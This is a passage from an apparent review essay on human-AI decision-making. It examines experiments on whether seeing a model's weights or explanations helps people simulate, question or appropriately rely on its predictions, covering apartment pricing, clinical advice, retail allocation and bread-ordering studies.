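The tree was clearly the easiest to simulate. The difference between logistic regression and the neural network was much smaller, and the confidence interval for the simulation task is consistent with no difference. This counts against the common practice of calling linear models interpretable and neural networks opaque. But the networks must have been small enough for people to attempt by hand, so the result doesn't mean that anyone could simulate a large one.

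*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* also counted the operations needed to run each model, and the counts suggest one reason for the tree's advantage. The count for a tree varies by case because a person follows only one path through the branches. For logistic regression and neural networks, it is the same for every case. A person pricing an apartment with the eight-feature formula likewise has to consider all eight weights, even when most of them hardly matter.

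How long people take to use a model depends on more than the number of operations. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) timed people using decision sets, which are lists of if-then rules. Longer rule sets slowed people down, but new concepts slowed them down more. Repeating the same variable in several rules had relatively little effect. An earlier paper on similar rules, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), gives an example of a new concept. A rule about an alien defines "windy" as "checking the news or coughing", and later rules use "windy" as a condition. This makes the rules shorter, but the reader has to remember the invented meaning.

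People in the 2019 experiments also answered faster when the rules left such a concept implicit than when they made it explicit, which the researchers hadn't expected. So naming a model's intermediate concepts to make it neater may also make it slower to use. These findings are mostly about response time, and the researchers only expect that people in a hurry would make more mistakes.

Adding the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms would make the apartment model more accurate on odd layouts. It would probably also make the model harder to simulate, because the user would have to calculate this new quantity before applying its weight.

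*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* also compared three tasks. People were fastest at simulation, slower at verification, in which they checked whether a given output was right, and slowest at counterfactual questions about what would happen if something changed. They were also least accurate on the counterfactual questions. The researchers suggest that people doing the two slower tasks first simulated the model and then used the result. If so, simulation may be a first step towards more demanding reasoning, but people can succeed at simulation and still fail at the step that follows.

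### What people read into explanations

The weights of a linear model contain everything needed to predict its output. Most explanations of complex models contain much less, and people may not realise what is missing. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, studied this with a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. They interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning and showed them three explanations of one applicant's score:

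- Feature importance shows how much each fact about the applicant raised or lowered the score.
- A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest changes that would have led to a different score.
- An individual conditional expectation curve shows how the applicant's score would move if one feature changed and the others stayed the same.

The participants generally read each explanation correctly when it contained the answer to a question. When it didn't, they rarely noticed, and they made up an answer from plausible assumptions. Four thought that a feature with a negative contribution must need increasing. Seven assumed that the features in the counterfactual explanation were the most important. All nine judged a feature's importance from the shape of its curve and assumed that one applicant's curves would apply to other applicants.

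That last assumption would hold for the apartment formula, where a bathroom adds $350,000 to every prediction. A neural network can respond to the same feature differently in different cases, so a person who uses one applicant's curve for the next applicant may predict the wrong score. The curve may be especially unreliable if the next applicant is atypical.

Xuan and colleagues then tested 316 people online. Some questions could be answered from the explanation, and for the others the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation". People who saw only a feature importance explanation and a short note about what it showed answered 67.6% of the answerable questions correctly. Their overall accuracy was 49.3%, which implies that they got only about 37% of the unanswerable questions right.

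Showing people more explanations didn't reliably help. In the interviews, people who could see all three explanations at once often kept their original misreading and took another explanation as confirmation. A chatbot that pointed out what an explanation couldn't show, and then supplied one that could, worked better. It raised overall accuracy from 49.3% to 76.0% for feature importance and from 40.1% to 72.0% for the curves, even though people took the test without it.

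Some of that improvement may come from practice, because the chatbot groups had to ask at least ten questions and spent about six minutes longer on the study. Greater caution would also have raised scores on the unanswerable questions, since they all had the same correct response. Caution can't explain all of the improvement, because accuracy on the answerable questions rose too. The test measured only whether people understood the explanations, and nobody had to decide whether the network's score was right.

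### Predicting a model and judging it

A person can calculate the prediction of $1,516,000 correctly without considering whether anyone would pay that much. Someone could complete the two-feature sum without knowing anything about housing, and without seeing that the home has only one bedroom, which is the detail that reveals the model's mistake. The eight-feature sum includes the bedroom, but only as another $90,000 to add.

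The instructions in the apartment experiments may have made it harder for people to distinguish the formula from the market. People with the clear two-feature model read that "Each bathroom is worth $350,000." This accurately describes the formula, but it also sounds like a fact about what buyers pay. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues didn't test other wordings, so nobody knows whether "the model adds $350,000 for each bathroom" would have made people more critical.

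People can also predict a model badly for a good reason. On the apartments with odd layouts, people in the black-box groups guessed that the model would give a lower price than it did. The researchers suggest that these people assumed the model would take the layout into account. The assumption was sensible, since layout affects an apartment's price, but the model ignored it. When a model makes an absurd prediction, someone who expects a reasonable one will have a large simulation error.

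Better simulation didn't lead to better estimates on ordinary apartments either. In Experiment 1, the CLEAR-2 group's simulation error was $74,000 lower than the BB-2 group's, but the two groups were almost equally accurate about the sale prices.

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) examined this gap in a different setting in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*. A proxy task stands in for the task researchers really care about, and predicting a model's output is a common example. Participants looked at 24 photographs of meals with help from a simulated AI, which judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients and was right 75% of the time. It explained its judgement by listing the ingredients it had recognised for half of the meals, and by showing four photographs of meals it classed as similar for the other half.

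In the first experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and the explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. They were right 64% of the time, whether the explanation used photographs or ingredients. When the explanation contained a mistake, accuracy fell to 40% with photographs and 41% with ingredients. On this evidence, a designer could use either kind of explanation.

In the second experiment, people made their own decisions about the meals, and 65 of them had both the AI's recommendation and an explanation. When the recommendation was right, the two kinds of explanation again gave similar results. When it was wrong, people answered correctly 63% of the time with photographs but 48% with ingredients (p = 0.01), a difference that had not appeared in the prediction task. In one case the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, which is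 easy to see when photographs of fries appear next to the churros.

Buçinca and colleagues think the tasks gave different results because people avoid mental effort when they can. Someone predicting the AI's answer has to study the explanation, but someone deciding about a meal can skip it and accept the recommendation. A follow-up with eleven people fits this account. They did the decision task while thinking aloud, which made them pay more attention to the explanations, and their preferences then resembled those from the prediction task.

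Different people did the two tasks, so the study can't show whether the individuals who are best at predicting an AI are better or worse at catching its errors. Each person also saw only about three wrong recommendations with each kind of explanation. However, the researchers repeated both experiments with almost identical designs and got the same main results. These results show that a prediction test can miss a difference that matters for decisions, but not that it always will.

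People skipping the explanation can't fully account for the apartment results. In Experiments 1 and 2, everyone had to guess the model's price before giving their own. People shown the clear two-feature model used its weights well enough to make the best guesses. Yet on the three-bathroom apartment, the groups that could see the weights corrected the model less than the groups that couldn't.

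## Do people notice that a case is atypical?

The second premise of the argument for transparency is that people who see a model notice when a case doesn't suit it. Someone who sees three bathrooms, one bedroom and a price of $1.5 million has enough information to object, but they still have to compare the two room counts, and a visible formula gives them other numbers to look at instead. After their first three experiments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that showing the weights makes people less likely to notice unusual cases, and they ran a fourth to test this.

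### Overload and anchoring

Their explanation combines information overload with anchoring, in which a person's estimate shifts toward a number they saw earlier. By information overload they mean that numbers such as a model's weights draw attention away from other items on the screen, so a person may not notice an odd combination of features. They distinguish this from cognitive load, the demand a task places on working memory.

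In Experiments 1 and 2, people first guessed what price the model would predict, and their guess stayed on the screen while they gave their own estimate. Suppose one person uses the two-feature formula for the three-bathroom apartment and guesses $1,500,000. Another, who can't see the model's weights, assumes it will allow for the single bedroom and guesses $1,100,000. If each then settles somewhere between that guess and what they privately think the apartment is worth, the first person's estimate will be higher, even if their private opinions are identical. The model's actual prediction could also act as an anchor, but everyone saw the same prediction.

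If overload were the main cause, hiding the weights should help more with the eight-feature model, because eight weights should distract people more than two. If anchoring were the main cause, hiding them should help more with the two-feature model. People who saw all eight weights were the worst at guessing the model's price for ordinary apartments, so their guesses should have pulled them less strongly towards $1.5 million. For apartment 12, the appendix shows no significant difference between the two models in the effect of showing the weights (p = 0.069 in Experiment 1 and p = 0.129 in Experiment 2). The two influences may have cancelled out, or only one may have been present.

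### Pricing the apartments before seeing the model

The researchers recruited 1,000 new people for Experiment 3, paid them $1.50 each, and excluded one who reported technical problems. About 200 people joined each of the four groups from the earlier experiments. Another 197 saw the same screen as the BB-8 group but with the label "Human Expert" instead of "Model".

Participants practised on three apartments without a model, then priced all twelve test apartments in random order. They didn't yet know that a model existed or that they could change their answers later. The researchers then introduced the model, and participants went through the apartments again, with apartments 11 and 12 last. This time they saw their first price and the model's prediction before giving a final price, and they never had to guess what the model would predict.

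People who saw the weights now corrected the model's predictions for the odd apartments about as much as people who didn't (t(798) = −0.96, p = 0.337 for apartment 11 and t(798) = −0.19, p = 0.847 for apartment 12). A non-significant result doesn't rule out a real difference, but we can roughly estimate its size from the sums of squares in the appendix. For apartment 12, they imply that average deviation differed by about $3,000 between the clear and black-box groups, give or take $27,000. The difference was about $37,000 in Experiment 1 and about $67,000 in Experiment 2, after converting the Experiment 2 prices back to New York levels. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce a drop as large as the one from Experiment 2 (p of about 0.002), but the drop from Experiment 1 is borderline (p of about 0.06).

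Something about the new procedure therefore probably reduced the harm from visible weights, and both parts of the researchers' explanation fit. People had first looked at every apartment with no weights in view, so they had a better chance of noticing the third bathroom. The screen also showed their own first price instead of their guess about the model's prediction. They gave that price before seeing any model, so the clear and black-box groups should have had similar anchors. But the training differed too. In Experiments 1 and 2, people compared the model's predictions with sale prices for ten apartments, while in Experiment 3 they never saw how accurate the model was.

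#### Weight of advice

To measure how far the model's prediction moved people from their first price, the researchers used weight of advice, a common measure in research on advice-taking:

weight of advice = |u_2 − u_1| / |m − u_1|

Here u_1 is the person's first price, u_2 is their final price, and m is the model's prediction. A person might first price apartment 12 at $900,000, see the model's prediction of $1,500,000, and settle on $1,200,000. Their weight of advice is 0.5 because they moved $300,000 toward a prediction that was $600,000 away. The weight is 1 if they adopt the model's prediction and 0 if they keep their first price.

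People with the same deviation can have different weights of advice. If the model predicts $1,500,000, two people who finish at $1,400,000 both deviate from it by $100,000. A person who started at $800,000 took the model's advice and has a weight of advice of 0.86, while a person who started at $1,400,000 did not take it and has a weight of 0.

The measure is undefined when someone's first price equals the model's, so the researchers left those cases out. It also ignores the direction of the change. Someone who cut their price from $900,000 to $600,000 after seeing the model's $1,500,000 would score 0.5, although they had moved away from the model.

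The researchers had predicted that the CLEAR-2 group would give the model more weight than the BB-8 group. On the ordinary apartments, the averages were 0.64 and 0.60, which is not a significant difference (t(819) = 1.27, p = 0.205). But these groups differed in both the number of features and whether people could see the model's weights. The appendix compares everyone who saw the weights with everyone who didn't, and that difference is significant (F = 10.47, p = 0.001). Both CLEAR groups averaged 0.64, compared with 0.55 for BB-2 and 0.60 for BB-8.

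The researchers had not pre-registered a hypothesis about that second comparison, and in Experiment 1 people who saw the weights had stayed slightly further from the model's predictions on ordinary apartments. If the effect is real, it favours transparency, because moving towards the model's predictions usually helped on ordinary apartments, and people who saw the weights did no worse on the odd ones in this experiment.

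The "Human Expert" label did not significantly change deviation (p = 0.655) or weight of advice (p = 0.704), so there is no sign that people followed the black-box predictions because they thought a machine had made them.

### An alert about the layout

For Experiment 4, the researchers recruited 800 new participants, paid them $1.00 each and gave them all the two-feature model. They randomly assigned participants to see the model's weights or not, and to receive an outlier alert or not. Participants trained on five apartments with the model's predictions and the sale prices, then priced five ordinary test apartments and three more. For each test apartment, they saw the model's prediction without having to guess it first, rated their confidence in it, and then gave their own price.

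Two of the last three apartments were odd, with an ordinary one-bedroom between them. One was the 726-square-foot apartment with three bathrooms from the earlier experiments. The researchers also invented the other, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 350 square feet. The formula gives $1,140,000 for this apartment, which is $1,050,000 for the bathrooms plus $350,000 for the floor space, minus $260,000.

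For both odd apartments, people in the alert groups read in red text that the apartment had "an unusual combination of # Bedrooms and # Bathrooms" and were asked to "take the unusual configuration of this apartment into consideration" when making predictions. These are the average prices people gave.

| Apartment | Model's prediction, rounded | Clear, no alert | Black box, no alert | Clear, alert | Black box, alert |
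|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bathrooms, 726 sq ft | $1.5 million | $1.43 million | $1.32 million | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |
| 3 bathrooms, 350 sq ft | $1.1 million | $1.03 million | $0.92 million | $0.89 million | $0.84 million |

Without the alert, people who saw the model's weights again corrected it less than people who didn't (t(393) = −3.65 for the larger apartment and t(395) = −3.51 for the smaller, both p < 0.001). With the alert, the difference was not significant for either apartment (t(401) = −0.004, p = 0.996 and t(394) = −1.64, p = 0.101). Averaged over whether people saw the weights, those who received the alert gave prices a little over $100,000 lower than those who didn't (t(791) = −4.72 and t(795) = −5.00, both p < 0.001).

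The best evidence on anchoring comes from the groups without the alert, where nobody wrote down a guess about the model. Visible weights still raised the average price of the larger apartment by $110,000, so anchoring on one's own guess can't be the whole explanation, though it may have added to the effect in the earlier experiments. People could also still do the sum in their heads, as some seem to have done in the pilot for Experiment 3.

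#### Did the alert remove the difference?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the harm from visible weights disappears once people see an alert, but their tests don't quite establish this. The difference between the clear and black-box groups was significant without the alert and non-significant with it, and those two results might differ only by chance. To rule that out, they would have to test the interaction, which is whether the alert changed the size of the difference between the groups. They report no such test, and the appendix has no table for Experiment 4.

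The published t-values allow a rough test of whether the alert changed the difference between the clear and black-box groups, assuming that difference is about equally uncertain with and without the alert. On the larger apartment, the difference fell from $110,000 to almost nothing with the alert, which would be unlikely by chance (p of about 0.01). On the smaller one, it fell from $110,000 to $50,000, which could easily be chance (p of about 0.19). So the alert probably helped people with clear models more than people with black-box models on the larger apartment. The evidence is weak for the smaller, stranger apartment, where people with clear models still gave the higher price on average.

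The experiment also didn't test whether an alert would work as well with the busier eight-feature display. The researchers left out the eight-feature model because the number of features had seemed to matter little for odd apartments. But in the appendix for Experiment 3, the number of features had a clear effect on deviation for apartment 12 (F = 10.26, p = 0.001). The paper doesn't give the direction of this effect.

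### Did people miss the layout, or accept it?

If people who saw the weights had overlooked the layout, an alert about it should have lowered their prices to those of the black-box groups. It roughly did, but the alert also told people to take the layout into account, so some may have lowered their price because the researchers evidently wanted a change.

The black-box groups give some reason to suspect this. With the alert, their average prices were $50,000 lower for the larger apartment and $80,000 lower for the smaller one. Information alone should have made little difference to people who had already noticed the layout, so either many of them had missed it too, or the instruction lowered prices whether or not people had noticed. Experiment 4 did not test an alert that only stated the number of bedrooms and bathrooms, or the same red text on an ordinary apartment. Either test would help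 to separate these possibilities.

Alternatively, people who saw the weights may have noticed the three bathrooms and accepted the amount the formula added for the bathrooms. The prices people predicted don't show whether they noticed. For those who did notice and accepted the amount, the alert may have worked by making the formula look less reliable.

"Overload" may be too strong a word for what happened in Experiment 4, since the two-feature formula has only two weights and one deduction. It seems more plausible that seeing the weights prompts people to do the sum, which uses only bathrooms and square feet, and that they have less reason to look at the bedroom count while doing it.

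The researchers inferred overload from people's price estimates rather than measuring it. A simple question afterwards, such as how many bedrooms the last apartment had, would have shown whether people with clear models were more likely to overlook the layout.

People who had just read an alert that the 350-square-foot apartment was unusual still priced it at more than $800,000 on average. Two larger real apartments, each with one bedroom and one bathroom in about 540 square feet, sold for $525,000 and $556,000. Unless many people ignored the alert, which was in red, failing to notice the layout can't explain all of their error.

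### Where people look

Eye tracking can test more directly whether explanations distract people from the case. A camera records where a person looks, and researchers count fixations, the brief pauses of the eye on one spot. If explanations are distracting, people should spend less time looking at the case when one appears.

Adding reasons to a system's advice drew attention from the shift plan to the advice in a small hospital experiment by Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), reported in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*. Twelve ward managers or their assistants and four nurses reviewed a monthly shift plan with a system that suggested six changes, such as giving a nurse a day off. Each person used one version that listed only the changes and another that added a short reason to each, such as "reduction of overstaffing". With the reasons, the median share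 of viewing time on the advice rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, and the share on the shift plan fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. Both differences remained significant after a correction for multiple tests (p = 0.037 and p = 0.020).

A planner would see from the plan that a suggested change was a bad idea, much as someone would see the problem with the apartment from its bedroom count. Rollwagen and colleagues suggest a more favorable interpretation, that the reasons made it less necessary to check the plan by eye. We can't tell from their data which view is right, because they counted how many suggestions people accepted, not how many bad ones they caught. People accepted about 4.5 of the six changes with either version.

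Some of the shift is also unavoidable, because extra text takes time to read and so leaves a smaller share of viewing time for the rest of the screen. The researchers found no reliable change in the number of seconds people spent on the plan. Viewing time is a limited guide to thought. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a systematic review of 23 comparative studies, doesn't count longer viewing as evidence of comprehension, trust or mental effort unless other measures support it.

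Another part of the nurse-scheduling study suggests that people find what a display flags for them. The system forecast how many staff each shift would need and highlighted the days that required action. People picked out these days almost perfectly, whether or not the charts also showed how uncertain the forecasts were. Their average F1 score, which penalises both missed days and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect answer, was between 0.94 and 0.96. When they had to find the most or least uncertain days themselves, it was between 0.28 and 0.50. These questions were also harder because many people misunderstood the uncertainty display.

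#### Explanations that send people back to the case

Explanations can also increase the attention people give to a case. Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, asked 56 medical students and doctors to judge whether chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. Each person saw 24 X-rays with a recommendation from a simulated AI, which was right for 18 and wrong for six. Half the participants could open a card that named a region of the image to check and the signs to look for there. The card gave no further diagnosis and no confidence score.

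When the AI was wrong, people who had the card looked back and forth between the recommendation and the X-ray more often and spent longer on the X-ray. An exploratory analysis also suggested that they were less likely to adopt a wrong recommendation without checking it. Extra reading alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because the card takes time to read on every X-ray, whereas the difference was clearest when the AI was wrong.

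Unlike a list of weights, the card is useful only to someone who looks at the image again. Someone who reads "$350,000 per bathroom" learns about the formula and can use it without looking at the apartment again. An equivalent card for apartments might prompt users to check whether the number of bathrooms makes sense for the number of bedrooms, which is close to what the outlier alert did. Attention to a case may therefore depend less on whether people get an explanation than on where it directs them.

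#### Surprise and attention

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that participants' attention to an explanation depended on how surprising it was, although the researchers had assumed that participants would look at all explanations with the same care. This could be a particular problem for a fixed formula. By the time people in Experiments 1 and 2 reached apartment 12, they had seen the same weights on 21 other apartments. The $350,000 was already familiar, even though it now caused a very large mistake.

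An alarming recommendation can attract attention even without an explanation. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, observed 19 intensive care doctors treating a mannequin in a simulated ward. The doctors chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw an AI's recommendation alongside four kinds of explanation and could revise their doses. Some recommendations were deliberately unsafe. The doctors made an average of 962 fixations on the AI screen when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe (p = 0.002).

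Almost all of that increase went to the recommendation itself. Each explanation received about 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, but with so few doctors, the researchers couldn't distinguish this difference from chance. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, also based on simulated intensive care, reports that unsafe advice similarly drew more attention than safe advice, while attention to the explanations did not differ. The doctors stopped unsafe recommendations more often than safe ones, but did not stop all of the unsafe ones.

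These doctors had examined the patient and chosen a dose before they saw the AI's advice, like the people in Experiment 3 who priced each apartment first. They were also trained to recognise a dangerous dose. Under those conditions, people seem able to spot a bad recommendation from the output alone, which is all a black-box model shows. Nagendran and colleagues also found no correlation between how useful doctors rated an explanation and how much they looked at it.

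### Mental effort

Cognitive load is easier to measure than attention because researchers can ask people how demanding they found a task. But it is less direct evidence about the apartment experiments. The proposed problem there is that people look at the wrong thing, and a person can overlook a bedroom count without finding the task demanding.

Finding a decision easy can even be a warning sign. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), people reported less cognitive load and relied on the AI more when its confidence was high than when it was low. Relying on it more is sensible when the confidence is justified, but models tend to be overconfident on atypical cases, and a person who finds the decision easy has little reason to look again.

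The amount of detail in an explanation also matters. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) examined how mental demand and stress in breast cancer care changed as explanations became more detailed. It concludes that overly detailed explanations can take extra effort to process, especially when they conflict with how users already think about the problem, and that short, visually clear ones have the most potential to reduce effort. But the evidence is mixed. The paper also cites earlier work that found no significant difference in mental load between people with and without explanations.

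A lighter explanation doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions either. *Engaging with AI* (2025) calculates an "explanation information load" for six ways of presenting an AI's advice. The score was 1.204 for asking users for feedback, 1.520 for visual explanations, and 1.965 for questions posed by the AI. None of these three significantly improved people's performance (p = 0.674, 0.673 and 0.302), although the third had a load over 60% higher than the first. The researchers argue that users need a manageable amount of information and some account of the model's reasoning. The score describes the explanation rather than its reader, so it can't show whether anyone felt overloaded or missed something on the screen.

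## Does seeing a model make people overconfident?

The third premise of the argument for transparency is that seeing a model does not distort people's confidence in it. Confidence can be distorted in two ways, which lead to opposite errors.

People who see a model can be overconfident in two ways. They may trust the model too much, assuming its predictions are sound because the formula looks sensible, which leads to overreliance. Or they may be too sure that they understand the model. They see how it arrived at a prediction, think they know what it got wrong, and change a prediction they should have left alone, which is overcorrection.

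| | Model about right | Model badly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Too much confidence in the model | Stays close and does well | Corrects too little |
| Too much confidence in one's own grasp of it | Departs from a good prediction | Corrects it, perhaps for a wrong reason or by the wrong amount |

When a model is usually right, trusting it too much does little harm on ordinary cases, but overruling it usually makes the prediction worse. A study with few atypical cases will therefore tend to detect the harm from overcorrection but not from overreliance.

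### Confidence ratings in the apartment experiments

People who saw the weights corrected the model's prediction for the three-bathroom apartment too little, as they would if they were too confident in the model. The experiments also measured that confidence on a five-point scale, from certain that the model was wrong to certain that it was right.

In Experiment 1, the CLEAR-2 group's confidence ratings averaged 0.25 points higher than the BB-8 group's (t(994) = 4.27, p < 0.001). Cohen's d, the difference as a fraction of the spread in people's answers, was 0.23, which Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues call small. In Experiment 2, the difference was not significant (t(594) = 1.03, p = 0.303, d = 0.07). If ratings varied about as much in both experiments, the combined estimate is a little under 0.2 points. A slight increase in confidence is therefore plausible, but the researchers had not pre-registered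 a hypothesis about it.

Even a real increase in confidence would only weakly support the idea that overconfidence caused the errors on apartment 12. The comparison covers the ten ordinary apartments, where the two groups deviated from the model by about the same amount, so the extra confidence didn't change what people did. It also mixes the effect of seeing the weights with the effect of having two features instead of eight.

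Ratings may also predict behaviour poorly. Musolff and Zimmermann (2025), in *Model Uncertainty*, asked people to estimate a company's value when either of two models might be correct. When the models were complex, people acted as if they were certain which one was right, although their stated beliefs still reflected uncertainty. Someone could likewise give a price model a cautious rating and then copy its price.

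Comparing the ratings for apartment 12 itself would be more informative, though still ambiguous. High ratings from people who saw the weights could mean that the formula had persuaded them, or that information overload had made them overlook the layout, leaving them no reason to doubt the price.

### Overreliance and prior beliefs

To show that people rely on a model too much, researchers need to know what those people believed before seeing its prediction. Suppose two people accept a model's price of $1.2 million for an apartment. One knows nothing about local prices and has little else to go on. The other has good reasons to think the apartment is worth $700,000, but drops them on seeing the model's price. Both have zero deviation from the model's price, but only the second is clearly overrelying on it.

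Skirzynski, Glassman and Ustun (2024), in *On Interpretability and Overreliance*, controlled for people's prior beliefs and compared their decisions with a standard of rational behaviour. They found that interpretable models can lead to overreliance, and that the amount varies between models that most people would consider equally interpretable. Their method tests overreliance more directly than the apartment experiments, which could show that people followed a bad prediction but not how much trust their own knowledge justified.

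It is still only a workshop paper. In February 2026, Julian Skirzynski's page on dblp, a computer science bibliography, listed no later version under that title. Overreliance describes behaviour, so the result doesn't establish that people felt too confident. They might have relied on the model simply because it was easy to use.

Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022), in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, measured confidence more directly in a field experiment at a European public employment agency. Counsellors judged whether newly registered people had a low, medium or high risk of staying unemployed for a year or more. An algorithm with 95 features gave its own assessment, which the counsellor could keep or override. The counsellor then rated their confidence in the final assessment from 1 to 5.

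At three of six job centres, counsellors also saw the six features that had contributed most to the algorithm's assessment. The researchers inferred from counsellors' past choices which features the counsellors treated as strong causes of unemployment. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* reports that counsellors became relatively more confident when the explanation included those features, and that their confidence fell when it included others. Confidence also fell when those features were present but no explanation appeared.

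So the counsellors' confidence depended partly on whether the algorithm's output seemed to match their own judgement, which is a poor test of whether it is right. Wan and colleagues add that people easily mistake an explanation of the algorithm for an explanation of the world. For example, being 56 or over may raise the algorithm's risk score without causing long unemployment. People could misread the bathroom weight in the same way.

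The researchers assigned whole job centres to each condition, and with only six centres, local differences could have affected the results, although they argue that the counsellors were comparable. Counsellors could also give either the algorithm's assessment or their own as their final one, so a higher rating could reflect overconfidence in the algorithm or in their own judgement.

Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2021) found in *Expl(AI)ned* that people adjusted their beliefs unevenly after seeing how an AI weighed its inputs. The researchers interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already thinks.

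If the same thing happens with apartments, the two displays could have opposite effects. Most people already believe that bathrooms and floor space raise the price, so the two-feature formula would look right to them. The eight-feature formula would look wrong because it subtracts money for each room. That would fit both the CLEAR-2 group's slightly higher confidence and the CLEAR-8 group's tendency to stray from good predictions, but it is conjecture, because the apartment experiments did not record what people believed about prices before they saw the weights.

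### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often overestimate their understanding of how things work. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. In their original experiment, people rated how well they understood devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks, then explained step by step in writing how some of them worked and rated themselves again. The second ratings were lower because trying to explain a device had shown people how little they knew about it.

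People were much better at judging their knowledge of facts, procedures and film plots. The illusion was strongest for devices with many visible parts relative to hidden ones, perhaps because people mistake seeing the parts for knowing how they work together.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested the idea with model explanations in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*. They showed people without technical training how much each feature had contributed to individual predictions, and left them to work out how the model behaved in general. The study had 40 participants in supervised sessions and another 107 online. As with the zips and locks, people rated their understanding lower after the researchers had examined it.

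Anyone who can do the arithmetic in a two-feature linear formula can understand the whole formula. They may then feel that they also understand apartment prices, which are much harder to understand. The formula doesn't show how the housing market works or why buyers pay what they do. No experiment has tested whether understanding a model gives people the illusion that they understand its subject.

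Someone under the illusion that they understand a model may wrongly accept its prediction because the steps make sense, or wrongly overrule it because they think they have found a bad step. Chromik and colleagues measured understanding, so their results don't show which error is more likely.

The apartment data from Experiments 1 and 2 include people's confidence in their guesses of the model's prediction, rated before they saw the prediction. If the CLEAR-8 group were highly confident in guesses that were less accurate than the other groups', that would be direct evidence that they overestimated how well they understood the model.

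### Second-guessing a formula at a fashion company

The best-known evidence of people overruling a model they can see comes from Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade. Employees called allocators decide how many of each product to send to each store. For *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) ran a field experiment there and then held 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of them allocators.

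In *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, Brown reports that for half of the decisions, allocators got a recommendation from a weighted moving average of the last three weeks' sales, which anyone could check. For the other half, they got one from a machine learning model that used 16 weeks of sales and information such as promotions and holidays, and was much harder to follow.

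When allocators perceived a lot of uncertainty, they accepted more recommendations from the model they couldn't interpret, and they did better with it. Where the two algorithms performed similarly, overruling the simple algorithm led to more stores running out of stock, fewer items sold and lower revenue.

DeStefano and colleagues call the cause overconfident troubleshooting. An allocator rejects an interpretable algorithm's recommendation because they overestimate how well they understand complex processes. The interviews suggest that this often started when a recommendation surprised the allocator. The allocator looked for the reason, made up a story connecting the algorithm's inputs to its output, and used that story to overrule the recommendation.

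An invented example shows how easily this can happen. A store sells 10, 10 and 40 handbags in three successive weeks. A moving average that weights the weeks 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6 recommends sending 25. The allocator sees that the last week pulled the average up, decides that week's sales were a fluke, and sends 12. This corrects a mistake if a tour group bought 30 of the bags, but the store will run out if the bag has just become fashionable.

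In both cases, the allocator finds the input behind a strange output and corrects for it, as supporters of transparency hope. But the formula shows which week raised the number, not why sales rose that week. The allocator has to supply the reason, and a plausible explanation may feel as certain as the arithmetic.

Factors other than visibility could have produced the result. The allocators' peers had helped to develop and test the machine learning model, and DeStefano and colleagues think this made allocators more willing to accept its recommendations. *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues, 2024) also describes the simple model as the company's old system, so allocators may have distrusted it because they had watched it fail. The study could have avoided both problems by showing one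 group a model's workings and hiding the same model's workings from another, as the apartment experiments did.

The published results also average over all decisions, which could hide a benefit from overruling the simple model in atypical weeks. Allocators who overruled it too often overall might still have been right to do so in a week with a flood or a street festival.

### Showing people the steps

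Altintas and colleagues ran an experiment that kept the algorithm the same and varied what people knew about it. They analysed the decisions of 609 people who played the manager of a bread shop. Each day, participants chose how many loaves to order before knowing how many they would sell. Daily demand fell between 450 and 550 loaves for some participants and between 50 and 950 for others. Participants had to learn the range from experience, and they earned a bonus that depended on their profit.

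In each of 30 rounds, participants with the algorithm chose an order, saw the algorithm's recommendation, and then had to pick one of the two. Some received only general information about AI. Others received the reasoning behind the recommendations, a decision tree showing the steps that produced them, or both. A last group got no such explanation but saw the algorithm's running profit next to their own. The table gives the share of rounds in which people took the recommendation.

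| What people saw | Steady demand | Variable demand | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| General information only | 40.1% | 50.1% | 45.2% |
| The reasoning | 41.7% | 50.8% | 46.5% |
| The steps | 29.9% | 46.1% | 37.9% |
| The reasoning and the steps | 33.5% | 37.8% | 35.7% |
| The algorithm's profit | 41.2% | 54.8% | 48.2% |

The paper gives 39.9% as the overall figure for people who saw only the steps. This must be an error, because the figures for steady and variable demand average 37.9%, which also fits the reported comparison with the black-box group (p = 0.074). The difference between the black-box group and people who saw both the reasoning and the steps was clearer (p = 0.015).

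Learning the algorithm's reasoning did not make people less likely to take its recommendation, so the steps seem to be what put them off. With the groups combined, people who saw the steps took the recommendation in about 37% of rounds, compared with 46% for people who saw general information or the reasoning alone. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that chance would produce a gap this large about one time in a thousand.

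Only 52 of the 609 participants earned more than the algorithm, and on average people would have made about 10% more profit by always following it. Altintas and colleagues think people ignored it because of "computational overconfidence", meaning that those who understood the calculation believed they could do it themselves and improve on it. However, the researchers infer this from participants' comments and did not measure how well people expected to do without the algorithm.

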